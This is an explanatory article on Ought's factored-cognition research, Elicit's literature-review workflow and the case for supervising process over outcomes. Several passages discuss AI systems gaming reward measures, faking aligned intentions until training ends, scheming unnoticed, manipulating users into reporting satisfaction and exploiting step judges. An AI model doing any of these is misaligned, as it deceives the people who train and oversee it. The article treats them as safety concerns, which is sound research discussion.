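# Elicit's founders on The Cognitive Revolution and Ought's turn to an AI research assistant

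## Ought's research before the interview, 2017 to 2021

On 6 April 2023 Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, released *The Reasoning Revolution with Ought's Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller* (2023), an interview of more than an hour and a half. Byun and Stuhlmüller ran Ought, a nonprofit research lab that Stuhlmüller had started in 2017. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds, screens and summarises scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. Byun and Stuhlmüller returned to the podcast in April 2024 and again on 17 June 2026, for *Radically Better Reasoning* (2026).

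### The problem

Stuhlmüller had done a PhD at MIT on programming languages for AI, and he wanted to build tools that help people reason. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, another podcast interview from April 2024, he recalled that academia was a bad place to build them because academics can't easily hire great engineers. He said a startup had also seemed premature because the technology to put reasoning into machines wasn't ready, but a nonprofit lab could do research in the meantime.

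Ought worried about which tasks machine learning gets good at. In *What we do and why* (2019), the team wrote that people only knew how to use AI on tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. Go is such a task because each game ends with a winner, but choosing a climate policy or a career is not. In a June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Stuhlmüller gave the example of choosing which charitable causes to support, where results can take ten years or longer to arrive and still be hard to interpret. Meanwhile, he said, developers optimise what they can measure, as Facebook does when it maximises the attention people give its feed rather than the value they get from it.

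When results come too late to check, people can check an expert's reasoning instead, but only in part, because they consult experts who know more than they do. Stuhlmüller deliberately posed a harsh version of this problem. He assumed that the experts, human or machine, don't care at all about the people consulting them and try only to get the highest score those people will give. He then asked how to assign scores so that these experts end up as helpful as an expert who does care.

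### Splitting a question into a tree

Ought's proposal was factored cognition: split a hard piece of thinking into small subtasks, and give each one to a worker (a person or a model) who sees only that part of the whole. Stuhlmüller's talk contains a good small case:

- Should I get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
  - Which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts?
  - Which factors come up in the most recent clinical trial?
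  - Given how the options compare on these factors, what should I decide?

If one expert answers the top question with "no, the risks outweigh the benefits" and another with "yes, over ten years it pays for itself", a layperson can't tell which answer is better. The Reddit question is much easier. One worker reads ten posts and lists the factors, and anyone who doubts the list can read the same posts. Another worker does the same for the trial. The question about what to decide is still too big to check directly, so the worker assigned to it splits it again, and the splitting continues until every question at the bottom is small enough to answer and check on its own. Each worker then uses the answers to their subquestions to answer the question they were given, and this repeats up the tree to the top question.

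The idea comes from the work of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board and donated to it. Alignment research is about getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano's scheme, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, builds a strong system out of a weak one by repeating two steps. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into pieces and passes them to several copies of a model. Together they should manage more than the person could alone. In the distillation step, engineers train a new model to imitate what the person and the copies produced together. The person then gets copies of the new model, and the steps repeat. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes splitting deliberation into many small tasks as a central part of this scheme, because machine learning can imitate what people do on small tasks and then apply what it has learned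 repeatedly.

Each round adds a level to the tree. With three subquestions per question, five levels of splitting give 3⁵ = 243 questions at the bottom, and ten levels give 59,049. Nobody would have to run a tree that size, because each new model learns to directly give the answer that the tree beneath it would have produced. This is how the scheme is supposed to exceed human ability, which imitating individual people probably can't do.

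All of this depends on whether hard thinking can be divided into smaller tasks, and it may not be possible. Stuhlmüller himself gave a difficult example in 2018, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has spent a long time building up concepts, and it isn't obvious how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each could replace that.

### Experiments with people

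Ought tested the idea on human participants because the language models of the time couldn't do the work. By July 2018, Ought had run only informal single-user trials, and the team thought it should already have been further along (Ought, 2018).

The relay experiment followed that autumn. Programmers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document of notes and the code so far before handing everything to the next player. By the end of the year, Ought (2018) had counted 98 sign-ups and about 47 hours of work, in which players made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them.

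Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but Ought made no rigorous comparison with solo players, so nobody can say how many of the failures came from dividing the work. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem of this kind, and 15 of the 40 problems got fewer than five turns, which is 40 minutes of work at most. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Dividing the work surely caused some of the failures, though. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because ten minutes wasn't enough to find it. Ought drew a few practical tips from the relay, such as spending part of a turn tidying up for the next player, but said it had learned nothing substantial yet about which ways of splitting a problem are most promising.

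The relay also let players ignore the tree structure, whereas Mosaic, a web app that Ought built, enforced it. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

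In March 2019 the team switched from dividing up the work of producing answers to dividing up the work of judging them, which Ought called factored evaluation. Experts would now produce whole answers however they liked, and the workers would share the task of evaluating them. Ought gave several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from fragments. The trees for producing answers had also become extremely large. Finally, a judgment that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a reward for training a model, whereas a demonstration only gives the model something to copy.

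The first version was a game about Pitchfork album reviews. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to decide which of two experts was describing a review correctly. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was honest and the other tried to win with a plausible falsehood. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a different judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. The experts could not lie about quotations. Ought had hoped that players would develop good questioning strategies, but they didn't. One tree of questions ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 participants, without producing an answer to the top question. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

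The team therefore ran a simpler experiment, which Ought (2020) wrote up as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false (at least 90% likely to be so, in the expert's view). The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its supporting and opposing quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

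Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. It did not report how many people took part in this experiment, but at least four different people judged each step. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working on Ought's experiments overall. The team compared judges who saw only the claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the full argument with subclaims, one step at a time (depth 2). Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

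| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one false claim, which is better than chance. When the judges saw only the claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

These results are favorable partly because Ought chose how to combine the judgments, and where to set the threshold for passing a step, after seeing the data. Under another reasonable setting (taking the median judgment and requiring 75%), depth-2 accuracy falls to 0.55, while calling every claim false would have scored 0.51. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method brittle. The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters most for Christiano's scheme, since deeper trees are supposed to do what shallow ones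 can't. Ought could not show a significant difference between the two depths, even though some of the depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought's employees had also written the claims, and were told to pick ones that suited depth-2 trees.

One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer meant as a jibe at immature adults. Ought described the general pattern with probabilities: for a claim *S*, a quotation *q* and the whole text *t*, P(*S* | *q*) can be above 0.6 while P(*S* | *q*, *t*) is below 0.1. The context that corrects the impression is scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and cannot fit in a 200-character rebuttal. True claims were hard to support for the same reason when a reviewer conveyed an opinion over two paragraphs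 without ever stating it. Ought expected that it would help to use larger trees and to let the experts who wrote the rebuttals explain their objections as well as quote the review, but it had not tried either. Because this kind of error occurs when workers see only part of the text, which is the defining feature of factored cognition, it is hard to be sure that adding more parts would fix it.

### From forecasts to literature reviews

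Ought finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The plans in the write-up had extended to depth-five trees and claims about whole collections of books, but the team built a product next. Byun explained the move in the 2024 Latent Space interview by saying that published research only has an effect once somebody else puts it into a product, and that she and Stuhlmüller were "product people at heart" who wanted a more direct route. She didn't mention the brittle results in her answer.

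The first Elicit was a tool for judgmental forecasting, which uses human judgment to forecast questions that lack enough relevant data to extrapolate from, such as whether China will invade Taiwan. Users broke a question into parts and attached notes and probabilities to ranges of outcomes. Elicit then returned a full probability distribution and whatever else their stated beliefs implied. It accepted overlapping ranges and inconsistent numbers. It also saved every version of a forecast, so that once the outcome was known, users could find out which consideration they had missed.

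Byun said the founders had first considered literature review but dropped it because they expected many other people to build tools for it. Forecasting appealed to them partly because it applies to so many decisions. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that a decision about spending $10 million on advertising amounts to two forecasts, one of revenue with the ads and one of revenue without them. Forecasting was also a clear example of the problem Ought was founded to work on. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, needs fast feedback, and a long-range forecast gives none for years. Training a system to imitate human forecasters probably wouldn't make it much better than they are. Ought therefore called forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking in general. People would do most of the work at first, Elicit would gradually suggest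 more of the reasoning, and users could still inspect parts of it when they couldn't evaluate the whole.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020, changed Ought's plan. Ought had already tried to automate decomposition with its predecessor, GPT-2. One exercise was to estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, which can be broken down into the volume of the frog divided by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. GPT-3 was far more general, and Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* offered forecasters a way to use it for the early stages of their work, such as finding relevant publications and datasets. By then the founders had noticed that forecasters were struggling more with research than with probabilities. Byun has dated the decision to build a product to the start of 2021. That date fits the research assistant, but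 not the forecasting tool, which was already in use by October 2020.

The team spent some months trying out research tasks, and people who signed up kept asking for help with literature reviews. Byun describes the demand as overwhelming, though Ought's *Elicit*, a 2022 progress report, puts it at around 30% of the researchers signing up, by far the largest group. Byun was nervous about it, but Stuhlmüller thought literature reviews were the right kind of problem even if the team didn't know what they were doing. He built the first version in a weekend. It returned a list of often irrelevant claims from often irrelevant papers, and the team pinned printouts of bad results to the wall to shame themselves into improving it.

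Ought had better reasons than demand alone for choosing this task. Researchers need to know what is already known before they can add to it, and systematic reviewers, who gather and assess all the studies on a question, already follow explicit, reproducible steps. The task therefore suited a lab that wanted to supervise a system's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Over about seven months, Ought built a workflow of about ten linked subtasks, including ranking papers, summarising each abstract in a sentence, and extracting details such as the population studied. Language models now did the kind of small tasks that the lab had once given to people.

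## The founders' case for supervising the process, 2022 to April 2023

When Byun and Stuhlmüller spoke to Labenz in April 2023, they had been arguing in print for a year that Elicit's chain of small subtasks was a safer way to build AI. The chapter list published by The Cognitive Revolution begins with why AI doesn't serve better reasoning and what limits the current paradigm, then moves to six years of experiments in "composable thinking". The three spent a few minutes on eliminating errors, which people and AI systems both make, and about seven on a product philosophy labelled "interpretability by construction". Later chapters cover the difficulty of evaluating such a system, a knowledge-work "assembly line", and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. This outline is based on the chapter list, and the arguments below come from what the founders and their colleagues wrote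 in 2022 and early 2023.

### Why judge the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case most fully in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end is end-to-end training, in which engineers optimise all the parts of a system together for one final objective. At the other end, people split a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

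Their example of the outcome end was MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its networks takes a state and an action and returns the next state, as a model of the world would. Training adjusted all of MuZero's networks together to earn reward, so this one only had to be useful to the others and did not have to represent the game in a way that a person could read. The James Webb Space Telescope was their example of the other end. Engineers could not launch a hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked. They trusted the telescope because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

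The founders grouped literature review with the telescope. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could define the question, search for papers, and check whether each study is a randomised trial with a similar enough population and an acceptable risk of bias. They would then summarise the studies that pass, or loosen the question and search again if none do. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this "far from a great process", but a researcher can check every step of it.

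They gave two main reasons for preferring process. One was Ought's original worry about tasks where results arrive too late to learn from, which they now thought included AI policy and alignment research. If AI improves only where feedback is quick, it will get better at persuading people and designing toxic molecules before it gets better at working out what to do about either.

The other reason was that capable systems will game whatever measure people train them on. A measure of success can't fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good. If the easiest way to a high score is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, a system under enough pressure to score well will eventually do it.

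A reader put the worry more bluntly in August 2022, in the question-and-answer session Ought's *AMA*, by asking why a system that plans its way through vague, complicated problems wouldn't kill everyone. Ought pointed to an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about systems trained end to end on human evaluations. Such a system earns the same reward whether it has the right intentions or is only faking them until training ends, because the score can't tell the two apart. Ought's answer was to build reasoning out of parts that are "not jointly end-to-end optimized", and it gave a small example along these lines:

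- Was the trial double-blind?
  - Were participants kept from knowing which treatment they got?
    - Did the trial use a placebo?
      - Where does the paper discuss placebos?
      - Does this particular paragraph report one?
    - Could participants tell whether they were getting it?
  - Were the researchers kept from knowing too?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level and the phrases it relied on, so anyone can compare those phrases with the answer. This is what "interpretability by construction" means. Researchers usually train a large model and then try to find out what it has learned, whereas Ought wanted to combine small models whose jobs were already clear.

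The reader still worried that the small models might be misaligned too. Ought replied that a smaller model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that a narrow task makes it easier to collect feedback and to find failures by deliberately attacking the model. That lowers the risk without removing it, and it helps less if the small steps turn out to need the largest models. Ought also admitted that it probably couldn't avoid end-to-end training altogether. It didn't rely on the argument that Elicit only gives advice, since advice and action are hardly different for a very capable system.

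### Two meanings of process supervision

People use "process supervision" for two quite different things, and the arguments above don't support both equally.

In step-level reward, one model writes out a whole solution and a judge scores each step. Training then makes highly scored steps more likely. But the model may not have used the steps it wrote to reach its answer.

In composition, ordinary code calls a language model once for each small step and passes the answers along. Developers may train or prompt the model for a particular step, but they don't tune all the steps together for the final result. Ought mainly meant composition when it talked about supervising the process. Its definition was broad enough to include rewarding steps that people endorse, but Elicit was a composition, and the reply to Cotra's argument depends on the parts having been built separately.

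The difference matters most when someone inspects the reasoning. If a model writes "the control group received sugar pills, so there was a placebo", it may have reached that answer for some other reason and produced the explanation to fit. If one call instead records what the control group received, and a second call is given only that note to determine whether it describes a placebo, the note must have influenced the answer. Ought's researchers made this point in their January 2023 paper on Elicit, discussed below.

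Another advantage of step-level reward is that the system gains nothing from an action's later effects on the people giving the rewards, if they reward the action for how sensible it looks when the system proposes it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, took up process-based supervision in 2022 and cited Ought's post. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a commentary from July 2023, describes his version as a modest way to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour, and notes that the founders' version has different components. Karnofsky's version is now also known as MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

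### How errors build up

Splitting a task into steps creates more chances for error. For example, if a program has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the program is right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A check after each step that catches and corrects four in five errors would cut the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, and the program would be right 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time. With twenty steps, it would be right 36% of the time without checks and 82% with them.

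The checks have to be good, though. A checker that also changed more than about 4% of the correct steps into wrong ones would do more harm than good here. Checks also help less when a model checks its own work and tends to miss its own errors.

Correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer, because they still have to be combined. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites Ofir Press and colleagues, who found that when a language model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. They called this the compositionality gap, and found that having the model ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it.

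### Iterated Decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* was Ought's main experimental paper on composition, and Byun and Stuhlmüller were among its seven authors. Its method resembles ordinary debugging. A developer writes a simple program that splits the task into a few model calls and runs it on papers for which people have already written correct answers. The developer then finds the step that caused each failure, improves it, for example by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and runs the program again.

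Finding the faulty step is hard when a program makes hundreds of calls, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE. This open-source tool records each call's inputs and outputs and displays the calls as an expandable tree. A developer who sees a wrong answer about a placebo can use the tree to find out whether the program picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

The team tried the method on three tasks from Elicit's work. The first was to say whether a randomised trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and the groups in each, and to report how well participants in each group stuck to the treatment. The third was to answer questions about papers on natural language processing, using a sample from the QASPER dataset. The baseline was the method Elicit was already using, in which a small model picked the most relevant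 paragraph and a larger one answered from it.

| Task | Test items | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments were there? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which arms were there? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Did participants adhere? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions from QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the placebo task, for example, the baseline misclassified 14 trials. All of them had a placebo, and each time the baseline had failed to pick the paragraph where this was clearest. The developers then wrote a program that followed their own reasoning. It identified the trial's arms, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. They also added a cruder method that checked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo and then combined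 the answers.

Almost all of the improvement came from the cruder method. The careful reasoning about arms kept ending in "unclear", because whenever it identified a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might have guessed their group. A list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, nearly as high as the finished program. But keywords scored only 10% at describing the placebo, compared with the program's 65%. The comparison on describing placebos is better evidence for composition, but it is based on only 20 trials.

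For adherence, ICE showed that the baseline had wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, each time because of its choice of paragraph. To fix this, the program measured the probability that the larger model assigned to the sentence "the answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" for each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs where that probability was low. The share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%. Accuracy rose only to 61%, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 70%.

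These adherence scores are less impressive than they look, because the papers' text had information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, better than the baseline. Adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs and discarded some of them lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%.

The QASPER result is encouraging because the team reused the program from the trial papers. Here too, better selection raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and worked examples accounted for the rest of the gain. A good part of the paper's gains therefore came from better prompting, which can help a system with any number of parts.

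The experiments also didn't test the founders' larger claim. The baseline was a small composition, and Reppert and colleagues didn't compare their programs with a model trained end to end on the same tasks. The closest they came was on the placebo task, where they put as much of each paper as would fit into a single prompt. This scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was. The developers also always had the correct answers and used them to decide which steps to fix, whereas composition was supposed to help most with questions nobody has answers to.

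### Two tests of rewarding steps

Two other groups tested step-level reward on school mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which they described as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural language task. They trained copies of a single language model in different ways on grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Another was given only a few worked solutions and then learned from those of its own attempts that reached the right final answer.

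The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the imitator and 23.5% for the model trained on answers. The DeepMind team then had people check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. They found at least one mistake in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the other model's. In one flawed solution, the model correctly worked out that someone uses 12 face masks in two days but wrote along the way that "there are 2 days in a day".

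The gap remained when the researchers added a reward model, which scores attempts so the system can pick a good one. Reasoning errors fell to 4.4% for the imitator and 12.4% for the model trained on answers. These figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

One result complicated the distinction between process and outcome. Uesato and colleagues trained some reward models only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet their scores for individual steps agreed with human judgments 85% of the time and with their training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for these models than working out the answer. The answer-only version's reasoning errors fell to 5.5% when the team trained it with such a reward model. The researchers warned that this might not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, bad reasoning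 usually leads to a wrong answer, but elsewhere an undesirable step can help, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

OpenAI's larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, came out on 31 May 2023, eight weeks after the interview. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition-style problems and paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the researchers compared methods of choosing one solution per problem. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

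The step-trained reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, as in the five-step example above. Its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. It also did better on 234 recent questions from school science exams and mathematics competitions, scoring 72.9% against the other model's 63.8%. The two large reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions. The model trained on step labels did better again.

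OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, though OpenAI said it didn't know how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics. Neither study tested composition, since a single model wrote each solution from start to finish. Lightman and colleagues didn't train that model on the step scores, so they couldn't find out whether it would learn to write flawed steps that the judge would score highly.

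### Objections

Ought itself raised the most serious objection, that end-to-end training may work better. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers could almost always improve any one measure by training all the parts together, though the parts would then no longer make sense on their own. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and then abandoned them. In January 2023 Reppert and colleagues predicted that outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" without better infrastructure.

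The founders hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting any change that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter on their post asked why anyone running such a system would include that rule under strong pressure to optimise for results. The commenter thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost, because many products can share one general vision network. The founders had already admitted that their self-protection mechanism looked fragile, and they also put some hope in future laws and norms. Their stronger reply concerns the tasks they cared about most, such as thirty-year forecasts. The result of such a forecast arrives too late to train on, so end-to-end training would have to use people's ratings of the forecast, which a system can learn to game.

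Some thinking may also not divide into steps, or nobody may know the right steps. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of laying out computer chips, where an outcome-based system needs only measurements such as power use and area, while a process-based one needs detailed expert knowledge of how to design a layout. A commenter on a summary that Ought posted in April 2022 added that human thinking itself seems mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable. Ought responded to this kind of doubt by saying that splitting a task is itself a task, which the system could eventually learn to do. In the August session it also admitted to worrying that it might "over-apply the decomposition hammer", and said, reasonably, that finding out where decomposition is useful was still part of the research.

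Finally, a judge may approve steps that only look good, and later work on step-level reward supports this concern. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a learned step judge's scores can exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing such judges with programmed checks where possible. Programmed checks suit mathematics and code better than literature reviews. As *PRO-Step* (2026) points out, a system that looks up documents needs a judge that can tell both whether a step follows and whether the retrieved passages support it, and most research on step judges has focused on formal reasoning.

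Composition avoids part of this problem, because no single model learns to please a judge across the whole chain. People can still put too much faith in a process because it looks sensible, as Ought's developers found when their careful reasoning about trial arms contributed almost nothing. Another commenter on the 2022 post doubted that modular systems stay easy to check as they grow. Given a system trained for a known goal and thousands of lines of human-written code that performed equally well, the commenter said they could probably predict the trained system's failures better. They also suggested that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the goal.

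## From nonprofit project to company, 2022 to 2024

In the August 2022 question-and-answer session, a reader asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller answered at length and mentioned the brittle experiments, which Byun did not mention in her later account.

### Reasons for a product

He said that when an experiment with human participants failed, the team couldn't tell whether decomposition was at fault or whether they had picked an unsuitable task. They could have studied essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, and choosing between them felt about as hard as designing the method. A product narrows the choice to tasks its users need done. For example, researchers who review trials need to know whether there was a placebo, so a method that finds this out is useful even if it works poorly on film reviews.

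Ought's approach also depended on people endorsing each step of the reasoning, so it needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to use it on. Researchers seemed to fit, and in Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022), the team called them "a particularly rigorous and skeptical group" who gave detailed feedback. Stuhlmüller added that his colleagues liked building things and learned faster by doing so.

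He didn't think this reasoning applied to alignment research in general. "If we were working on ELK I doubt we'd be working on a product," he wrote. ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. He could easily imagine that combining a product with research would do some other teams more harm than good. Even at Ought the two goals sometimes conflicted, because the most useful change for users might teach the team nothing about alignment, and the best fix for a product problem might be a bigger model. He expected that Ought would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit", and thirteen months later Elicit was a for-profit company.

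James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, gave the most ambitious reason in the same session. He said alignment researchers already knew many risks to avoid but lacked methods that were safer than the usual ones and could compete with them. Elicit was supposed to be an "existence proof" of such a method, which other developers would copy out of self-interest. To be that proof, Elicit would have to do about as well as an end-to-end system on the same task. Stuhlmüller accepted that standard when he said Ought wanted to keep up with, or exceed, what end-to-end training could do.

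### How Elicit answered a question

In April 2022, Ought published its most detailed description of Elicit's workflow for answering research questions, such as how creatine affects cognition. Over the next two years, the team mostly replaced individual steps with better ones.

1. Elicit searched for papers. At first it dropped words like "the" from the question and used the rest as keywords to fetch up to 1,000 titles and abstracts from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Ought later built its own search engine, which compares meanings, so that a paper about memory can turn up even if it never mentions cognition.
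2. It ranked them. One language model scored every abstract for relevance, and a second model, fine-tuned for the job, refined the order. In the 2022 version the top eight papers went on to the next step.
3. It summarised each abstract in one sentence that addressed the question. Ought had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 for this on roughly 2,000 examples. The team first labelled the result "Answer to your question", then changed it to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old label sounded too strong.
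4. It put the papers in a table, one per row, and the researcher could add columns such as the dose or the number of participants. For some columns, Ought prompted a model to use only the extract in front of it and to reply that the detail was "not mentioned in the paper" if it really didn't know. A much simpler classifier picked out the randomised trials.
5. It let the researcher check the work. As Byun and Stuhlmüller explained in a chapter for the OECD, users could expand an answer to see which parts of the paper it came from.

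By April 2024, the search step returned about 400 papers for ranking, and Elicit also flagged answers that a model gave low confidence. Sometimes one model answered the question and a different one estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that this can work better than asking the same model twice.

Checking mattered because the answers were often wrong. In April 2022 Ought told users to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate. In the comments on *The plan for Elicit*, which Ought posted that month, a team member said that about 10% of the summaries misrepresented their source and called this "obviously still unacceptable". Fine-tuning had at first made the summaries more relevant but also more likely to contain invented claims, which the team then reduced with better training data. A faithful summary could still mislead, since Elicit summarised bad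 studies the same way as good ones and offered only rough clues to quality, such as the sample size and the journal.

In early 2023 the team trained a new summariser by adapting Anthropic's constitutional AI method. They wrote down what makes a good summary, including that everything in it must come from the abstract, and used reinforcement learning to train an open-source model to meet those standards. The training was outcome-based because it rewarded finished summaries, but it applied to a single step. It was therefore compatible with the founders' argument against tuning all the steps together for the final result.

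### What remained of factored cognition

Elicit kept the division into small tasks and the ability to inspect each one. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that this had a practical benefit, because developers who know the steps from 200 million papers to an answer can find the one that broke. If they put everything into one large prompt and a new version of the model starts missing facts, there isn't much they can do.

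But Elicit mostly dropped the tree of subquestions. In Ought's early experiments, workers could split a question repeatedly, whereas Elicit's developers designed a fixed sequence of steps. In 2021 they tried to bring the tree back with "composite tasks", in which GPT-3 brainstormed research questions and split each into subquestions. Byun said this didn't work and that users found it overwhelming. A more general system at the end of 2022 also fell short. Notebooks, which Elicit announced in 2024, were the fourth attempt. A user could chain together searches, extractions and lists of concepts, test the sequence on a few papers, and then run it on thousands. The user chose the steps, and Stuhlmüller expected models to take over gradually as they got better at predicting what the user would do next.

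Training was also more conventional than in Christiano's scheme, since Ought fine-tuned individual steps on examples that it collected from contractors.

The range of questions narrowed too. Ought wanted AI to help with long-term forecasts, policy and other decisions where feedback comes late, but Elicit worked best on questions such as "What are the effects of X on Y?", where it could look up trials. The founders described this as a starting point. In 2024 Byun still hoped to move further into reasoning and decision-making, but for now Elicit was meant to be the best place to understand what is already known.

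Models that could read long documents weakened another part of the original design. Earlier models could read only part of a paper at once, so Elicit had to find the relevant passage first and answer from that, and the user knew which passage the model had used. When a model reads the whole paper, Elicit has to look for a supporting quotation afterwards, and a quotation can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. Stuhlmüller suggested deleting a passage and asking again to see whether the answer changes, but he called this expensive and hoped for a better method. Byun said longer contexts had shifted the team's focus from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of those tasks. Ought had made a similar change in its work with human participants in 2019.

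### The spin-off

In August 2022 Ought was trying to raise donations from individual researchers, and thought it might later launch more commercial products, such as a way for organisations to run Elicit on their own documents. Larger donors provided almost all of its funding. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of the lab's tax filings, shows that contributions made up $5.0 million of its $5.1 million revenue in the year to February 2023. As late as July 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) listed a recommended grant of $358,000 for general support.

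In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. Ought sold the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to the new company. Three board members, Christiano and the researchers Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell. According to the board, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, and they had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers.

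The tax filings show some of the preparation. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, the month after Labenz released his first interview with the founders. Stuhlmüller, who had also been a board member, stepped down as chief executive in August, and Evans replaced him. The three who decided were independent in that they had no stake in Elicit, but Evans and Christiano had served on Ought's board with Stuhlmüller since at least early 2018.

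The board said that Elicit could raise more money as a company, and so do more for the mission it shared with Ought, and that the equity stake Ought would hold made the sale financially prudent. The board didn't announce the price, the valuation or the size of the stake. Donors had paid for most of the work that went into Elicit, but without these figures outsiders can't judge whether the charity got a fair deal. The announced terms gave Ought no role in holding Elicit to its mission.

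Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by the venture fund Fifty Years. Individual investors included a former head of the drug company Novartis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers were using it every month, compared with about 1,500 people in April 2022 and 10,000 that August.

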